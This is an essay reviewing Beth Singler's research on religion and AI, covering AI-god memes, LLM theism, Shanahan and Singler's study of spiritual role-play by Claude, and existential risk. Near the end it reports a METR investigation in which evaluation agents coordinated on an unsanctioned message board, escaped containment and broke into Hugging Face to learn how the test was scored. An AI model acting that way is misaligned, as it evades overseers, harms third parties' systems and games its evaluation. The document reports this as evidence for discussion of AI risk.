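Boss also warned that talk of AI gods lets companies hide behind their machines, which he called "obscurantism". He wanted people to look for whoever builds and profits from the software. Singler welcomed this but doubted that priests and magicians were so different, since priests also make offerings in the hope of a result. She pointed out that Boss had made his argument with a Babylonian myth, which might only add more gods to the conversation.

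Carly Machado, an anthropologist at the Federal Rural University of Rio de Janeiro, thought that Singler relied too much on Christian theology. In *A New Updating of Religion* (2023), she recommended studying how people think about technology in Islam, Hinduism and Haitian Vodou, and in Afrofuturist and indigenous visions of the future. Singler agreed that there was plenty to study, but answered that many of the people she was describing had a broadly Christian background and mostly imagined a single god. This is hard to reconcile with the polytheism she had found in 2020. Because she searched only in English, the people she found were also more likely to have a Christian background.

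Machado also wanted more attention to power. She had heard from researchers who study work that evangelical app workers on the outskirts of Brazilian cities called the app a "blessing" that "fell from the sky" after a period of unemployment. She thought the blessing was really the curse of insecure work. This second-hand report is in some ways better evidence than the tweets, because the workers are religious and seem to mean what they say. But an evangelical who calls an app a blessing is most likely thanking God for it rather than treating the app as a god.

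Giulia Evolvi of Erasmus University Rotterdam gave the friendliest response. In *Comment by Evolvi to Singler* (2023), she praised Singler for studying a small sample closely and for looking at what people do instead of starting from a definition of religion. She then asked how anyone could identify a use of AI as religious without a definition. She also asked whether the tweets were the start of a new movement or a survival of old ideas, and Singler said they could be both.

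To address the problem of definition, Singler proposed a "theory of religious mind", under which researchers can assume that people have their own idea of religion and act on it, even if no scholarly definition captures what they are doing. This is a sensible rule for an anthropologist, but it does not always support her interpretation. One of the Twitter users loved the phrase because it was like "peace be with you" in "non religious" tech speak, so by that person's own idea of religion, it was not religious.

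### The AI Creation Meme

Evolvi also asked how Singler's approach might work with pictures. Singler pointed to *The AI Creation Meme* (2020), an article in the journal *Religions* about images of a human hand and a machine hand almost touching. The images rework Michelangelo's Sistine Chapel fresco *The Creation of Adam*, in which God reaches out to give Adam life. The European Commission had used one on the web page of its expert group on AI.

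Singler collected 79 examples. She took 76 from Google image searches for "artificial intelligence" and "artificial intelligence touching", and added three that she came across at the time: the Commission's picture, one from the television series *Star Trek: Picard*, and one from the conspiracy theorist David Icke's website. Nearly half came from stock image companies. Many of the others were on business and technology sites, and one Amazon seller had printed the design on blackout curtains. Because the second search term included "touching", the collection shows how the image varies but not how common it is among pictures of AI.

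In 53 of the pictures the machine hand is on the left, where Michelangelo put Adam, which suggests that humans are giving life to AI. In the other 26 the machine has God's place. Singler attributes the difference to composition, and does not conclude that these designers thought AI had created humanity. She gives more weight to other choices. The human hands are all white and, except for one woman's hand that appears in two mirrored versions, all male. She recognises that Michelangelo's God and Adam are white men too, but asks whom the modern versions favour. The usual colour is blue, which companies associate with trust and intelligence. Many designers add a spark between the fingertips that is not in the fresco, and Singler connects it with *Frankenstein* and early experiments with electricity.

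Singler argues that the borrowed hands bring the idea of creation into supposedly secular places and hint at an apocalypse in which humanity gives way to something else. She told FARSIGHT, a futures magazine, that such imagery brings a lot of "baggage" with it, and that people who are stuck for ideas naturally look at what already works. That may explain much of the meme's success, since an editor who needs a picture for an article on AI can quickly buy this one.

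It is unclear whether readers notice the picture's religious associations. Singler cites a survey of 218 visitors to the Sistine Chapel, but they were looking at Michelangelo's fresco, not a robot hand on a consultancy's website. Some people who see the picture probably think of Adam, while others may just see humans and machines working together. Interviews with viewers could have helped settle this. The article won the Digital Religion Research Award in 2021.

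## The University of Zurich: religion, chatbots and AI risk, since 2022

In October 2022 Singler became assistant professor in Digital Religion(s) at the University of Zurich. The post is part of a University Research Priority Programme of the same name, whose researchers study how religion and digital technology affect each other. For example, UZH News describes the theologian Sabrina Müller's work on "sinnfluencers" (from *Sinn*, German for "meaning"), pastors and others who discuss faith and everyday life on social media. The programme's second phase has fifteen projects in four clusters.

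Singler arrived halfway through the first phase and initially had no separate project. According to her CV (Singler, 2026), she has led one since January 2025, "Post-AI Religion and Religious AI: Reciprocal Disruption and Futures", with a postdoctoral researcher, a doctoral student and a research assistant. In March 2025 she also became the programme's co-director, which gives her a say in its strategy and funding.

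Her main posts have stayed the same since then. The project was still running in August 2026, according to a newsletter from the University of Zurich (2026). Her CV also lists her as a board member of the Digital Society Initiative, a university body for research on digitalisation, and a 2026 notice from the Initiative, *Thanks to AI, God fits right in your pocket*, identifies her as its co-director.

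"Post-AI", a term modelled on "post-digital", describes a society that AI already shapes, often without people noticing, not one in which AI is over. Singler and Eiviler want the project to question "disruption", a favourite word of the technology industry, and even the assumption that religion and AI have entered a uniquely new phase. The project's name undercuts this aim, since it includes "disruption" and "post-AI" suggests such a phase.

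### Rejection, adoption and adaptation

Routledge published Singler's *Religion and Artificial Intelligence: An Introduction* in 2024, though it is dated 2025. She built the book around twenty case studies. In the first half, she sorts religious responses to AI into rejection, adoption and adaptation.

Rejection of AI ranges from calling it demonic to raising minor practical objections. Lemasters (2024) reports in *Beth Singler, Religion and Artificial Intelligence* that some Muslims consider machines that look human to be haram, or forbidden. But Singler shows that the general claim that Islam forbids AI is false, since AI is already used in the Hajj, the pilgrimage to Mecca.

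Adoption means deliberately using the technology. AI and Faith's *Review and Response for Religion and Artificial Intelligence by Dr. Beth Singler* highlights the animatronic elephants that now perform Hindu temple rituals in place of live ones. Adaptation means religion changing more subtly as the society around it changes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, for instance, congregations moved their services online, which affected how authentic their members considered digital worship.

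The scheme shows that one religion can do all three at once. It is less successful at isolating what is special about AI, because neither a mechanical elephant nor a service over video requires it. Singler partly answers this in *Artificial Intelligence*, a university news article, where she told Ritter that worshippers may not realise that the applications they use contain AI. Adoption and adaptation are also hard to separate, since a congregation that adapts by streaming its services has also adopted a technology.

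In the second half, Singler turns to transhumanism, to new religious movements centred on AI, and to posthumanism, which she treats as the idea that something else will or should replace humans. One of the new movements, Theta Noir, looks forward to a "superorganism born of code". She also finds that some people in AI dismiss religion as illogical, and argues that religion still influences how they think.

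Lemasters, a philosopher, found the book better than expected for an introduction and recommended it for teaching. The main reservation was that philosophers might want more on what is real and what is right, such as whether religions should adopt AI at all, though Lemasters did not think an introduction had to settle this. Lemasters ends the review by saying that the book shows religion and AI to be "entangled and here to stay", though twenty case studies cannot show how long religion will last.

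AI and Faith's reviewer, a Christian, also praised the book and answered several of its discussion questions. In August 2025 the International Society for Science and Religion gave the book a prize in the category for professionals and educators. Both organizations had ties to Singler, who had been a fellow of the society since 2021 and a member of the AI and Faith network since 2024.

Her other book of 2024, *The Cambridge Companion to Religion and AI*, has sixteen chapters by eighteen authors. She edited it with Fraser Watts, partly because earlier books had mostly presented Christian, particularly Protestant, views. The *Companion* also covers Hindu, Buddhist, Jewish and Muslim responses.

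### Two conversations with Claude

In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), Murray Shanahan and Singler studied a chatbot's religious language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are built on large language models (LLMs), programs trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, held two conversations with Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. The first, on 6 and 7 March 2024, was about 43,000 words long and dealt largely with consciousness and selfhood. The second, on 20 March, was about 14,000 words long and focused more on myth and the end of the world. In both, Shanahan's prompts made the model less cautious than usual.

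The two researchers then read the transcripts much as Singler would read an interview with a believer, looking at style, vocabulary and the interviewer's influence. The first conversation was measured and philosophical. The second was ecstatic, and in it the model played the future Buddha Maitreya and later a goddess who shouted in capital letters.

The researchers found terms from Hinduism, Buddhism, Judaism, Christianity, Taoism, Gnosticism, Theosophy, paganism and Western magic. The mixture resembled the talk of the New Age believers Singler had interviewed, who also combine ideas from many sources. Some quotations were slightly wrong, including a mantra from a Buddhist sutra and an invocation by the occultist Aleister Crowley. They suggest that the model was assembling probable words without fully understanding them. That may be right, but the misquotations are weak evidence for it, because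 people who understand a scripture also misquote it.

Other terms had reached the model through futurists. The "Omega Point", for example, comes from the Jesuit priest Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who used it for a final union of all minds, centred on Christ. Transhumanists adopted the idea, often without Christ. This is a good example of what Singler means by entanglement, since a Catholic idea passed through a mostly secular movement and sounded religious again in a chatbot's output.

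The researchers also traced the conversations to online communities interested in "hyperstition", a term from a group at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. A hyperstition is a fiction that becomes true because people act on it. Some people who coax spiritual talk out of Claude hope to use this effect. If they publish enough stories about kind AIs, developers may train future models on them, and those models may turn out kinder.

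The paper's most vivid example is a chatbot that a developer trained partly on material from conversations between copies of Claude. The chatbot began to promote a pornographic internet joke as a prophecy. An anonymous user created a cryptocurrency based on the joke, and its market value passed 500 million dollars in little more than a week.

Shanahan and Singler could identify where ideas came from historically, but not which texts the model had learned them from, because Anthropic does not publish its training data and did not answer when they asked about its training. Shanahan also supplied much of the religious material himself. He asked for Maitreya and brought up Buddhism and hyperstition, so their appearance reveals little about what the model would have produced unprompted. The researchers also noticed a lack of specifically Islamic terms. This could reflect the training data, but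 Shanahan had also been steering the model towards Buddhas and goddesses.

They took no firm position on whether Claude was conscious, and suggested thinking of the model as playing a character who discusses its own consciousness. But they saw little reason to take its claims to consciousness seriously. They pointed out that this model did nothing between its turns, so its statement that it often thought about human history could not have meant what it would mean coming from a person.

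Singler's usual agnosticism also works differently here. When an Indigo told her about a spirit, she could leave open whether the spirit existed while assuming that her informant believed in it. With Claude, it is unclear whether there is a believer. That matters little for most of the paper, which traces where the words came from.

### Gods in the machine

Members of the public often ask Singler whether AI will create a religion. For an article in 2023, she collected answers from social media, blogs, fiction and interviews. Singler and Eiviler's summary lists nine kinds of "yes" and three kinds of "no", but not how many people gave each. Some people thought AI would never be religious because religion comes from a lack of intelligence. Others shared that view of religion but thought AI would be religious because it will be just like us.

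Some chatbot users think they have already met a god. In *Identities, AI, Religion and Hope*, an essay from a July 2025 conference, Singler says that every week people send her examples of spiritual beings they have found in publicly available chatbots, often without special prompts. She points out that chatbots tend to agree with their users, and mentions the Barnum effect, in which people take general statements, such as those in horoscopes, as describing them in particular.

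One of these gods has a small following. In 2023 Matthew Watkins and Jessica Rumbelow found that certain rare words made a language model produce odd text. One of the words, "Leilan", became associated with a goddess of light, and another, apparently the name of a cryptocurrency expert, with a dark "troll god". Watkins knew of this ordinary explanation for the second name but still suspected something transcendent. He called the phenomenon "LLM theism", and Singler published a chapter on it in 2026.

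Leilan's followers also publish commentary by AI-generated professors. Singler sent some of it, without its author's name, to theologians she knew at Cambridge. They disliked it, and one found it "too breathless" and wondered whether AI had helped to write it. She worries that readers without their training will be less suspicious. Her worry is reasonable, but the test was informal, and she does not mention giving them comparable work by a human, which they might also have found breathless.

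In the same essay, she discusses a May 2025 *Rolling Stone* report that people were losing loved ones to spiritual fantasies fed by AI. She asks whether the concern would have become so public if the fantasies had not been spiritual, and whether it is left over from older fears of "cults". That is a fair question about the press, but answering it would not show whether people are being harmed. In their 2024 paper, Shanahan and Singler more directly acknowledged reports of harm to people who had come to trust or depend on AI companions.

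They also predicted that religious and political movements centred on AI would continue to grow. Singler has elsewhere compared online religious groups to bubbles in a pond, which appear and then burst. Both could be true if many small groups fail while a few last. Frequent emails to her about chatbot gods are poor evidence of growth, because people who have found one are especially likely to write to a professor who studies them.

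Singler has compared these beliefs with Spiritualism. Scholars have linked its rise in the nineteenth century to the telegraph. If people could receive messages from across an ocean, perhaps they could also receive them from the dead. Unlike a telegraph, a chatbot composes the messages it delivers, and anyone with an account has direct access to something that seems to answer, without a medium or a priest.

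In *Deus in Machina*, an interview Farsight published in March 2026, Singler discussed Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who founded a church called Way of the Future. Levandowski had argued that an AI able to do everything a god can do would, for all practical purposes, be a god. Singler called this a kind of Turing test for divinity, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine's intelligence by how well it converses. She said that a religious believer would find the idea ridiculous because nobody can build God, while someone who thinks people have always made their own gods may see nothing new in it, and she declined to choose between the two views.

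She also argued that AI fits most easily into a simple picture of one all-knowing, all-powerful God. A particular Hindu goddess such as Durga would be harder to match, because people would need an AI with the goddess's traits. Yet in the same interview Singler cited a *Cambridge Companion* chapter about people who connect AI with Kalki, the last incarnation of Vishnu, who will come to restore the world. Kalki is also a particular figure, but it may matter more that he has not arrived yet, so believers can still imagine what form he will take.

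### Existential risk

Singler set out her view of existential risk, meaning dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, in a short 2023 essay, "How I Stopped Worrying and Learned to Question the Apocalyptic AI". She compared the quarrel between people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about a future catastrophe to a division within some faiths. Some believers work in the here and now, while others concentrate on a coming age of tribulation or the arrival of a god.

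In their 2025 chapter, Singler and Eiviler quote the essay at length and compare fears of AI with millenarian movements, which expect an imminent transformation of the world. They also draw on Lee Vinsel's idea of "criti-hype", criticism that warns against a technology while accepting and repeating inflated claims about it. Singler thinks scholars of religion and religious believers are well placed to recognise these patterns and explain them. She worries that dramatic stories distract people from more immediate ethical problems. Her examples include the idea of an AI race between countries, which encourages a narrow view of who should lead.

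In her 2025 essay, Singler said that her position on AI varies by issue. She objects to its environmental costs, its reliance on poorly paid workers and the use of authors' writing without their consent. She also fears that AI-generated text will choke out human expertise like bindweed in a garden, and thought this fear might put her closer to the "Doomers" who fear an AI apocalypse.

The chapter's main example of criti-hype contains a mistake. Singler and Eiviler quote a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and call it the "pause letter". The pause letter was a different document, which the Future of Life Institute published in March 2023. It asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The extinction statement, which the Center for AI Safety published that May, did not ask for a pause. The chapter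 also says Eliezer Yudkowsky was responding to the extinction statement when he called in *Time* for governments to be willing to bomb rogue data centres, but his article came out two months before it.

The difference matters to their argument because Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed the extinction statement. When company heads warn that their own products could become powerful enough to end humanity, it is easy to suspect the warning is also an advertisement, but it is harder to say this of a letter asking such companies to stop.

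The chapter's recommendation to use criti-hype alongside methodological agnosticism also raises a difficulty. An agnostic withholds judgment, but calling a claim hype means judging it to be exaggerated. Supporting that judgment requires evidence about what the technology can do, and it is not enough to show that a warning sounds like the Book of Revelation.

Randall Reed disagrees with Singler on this point. He accepts that people describe superintelligent AI in terms borrowed from God, such as unlimited power and knowledge, but he thinks such an AI "may become in fact an entity with god-like power" and therefore a real danger. In her 2020 article on people who felt blessed by the algorithm, Singler replied that he had missed how far scenarios like this are products of apocalyptic cultures.

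In her reply, she explains where the scenarios come from, but she does not show that Reed is wrong. People told stories about fire falling from heaven long before astronomers began tracking asteroids, and asteroids do sometimes hit the Earth. An idea's religious origins can still be a reason for caution. If people find a prediction convincing mainly because its plot is familiar, their confidence is not good evidence for it, and we would need evidence that does not depend on the plot.

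Some evidence of that kind now exists. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It covers an incident in July, when AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

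The incident shows agents getting out of a test that should have contained them and into another organisation's systems. That is worrying even to someone who doesn't expect an AI apocalypse, although it is far from god-like power and does not show that AI will destroy humanity. Singler's comparison with millenarian movements may help to explain how people talk about the incident, but it is not a reason to dismiss it.

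Singler mostly studies how people tell and use stories about AI, and what they borrow from older ones. She wrote in 2020 that she was not trying to solve the problem of giving AI the right values, and she has never estimated how likely a catastrophe is. Someone could think the danger is serious and still want to know why one frightening story reaches governments while another does not.

Her work with Shanahan also suggests that stories about AI could affect how dangerous AI is. Language models learn partly from this fiction, and the two researchers argue that it helps determine which characters a model can play. If so, a scholar who knows where our stories about vengeful and merciful machines come from may have useful advice for the people who choose the training data.
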